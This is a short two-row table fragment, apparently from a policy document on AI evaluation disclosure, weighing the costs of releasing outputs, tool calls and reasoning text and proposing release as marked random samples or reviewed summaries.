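| Outputs and tool calls | Staff time; may expose test items or help rivals train | Developer, other users of the test | A random sample with marked cuts |
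| Reasoning text | Rivals can train on it | Developer | A summary, with a reviewer reading the full text of doubtful cases |
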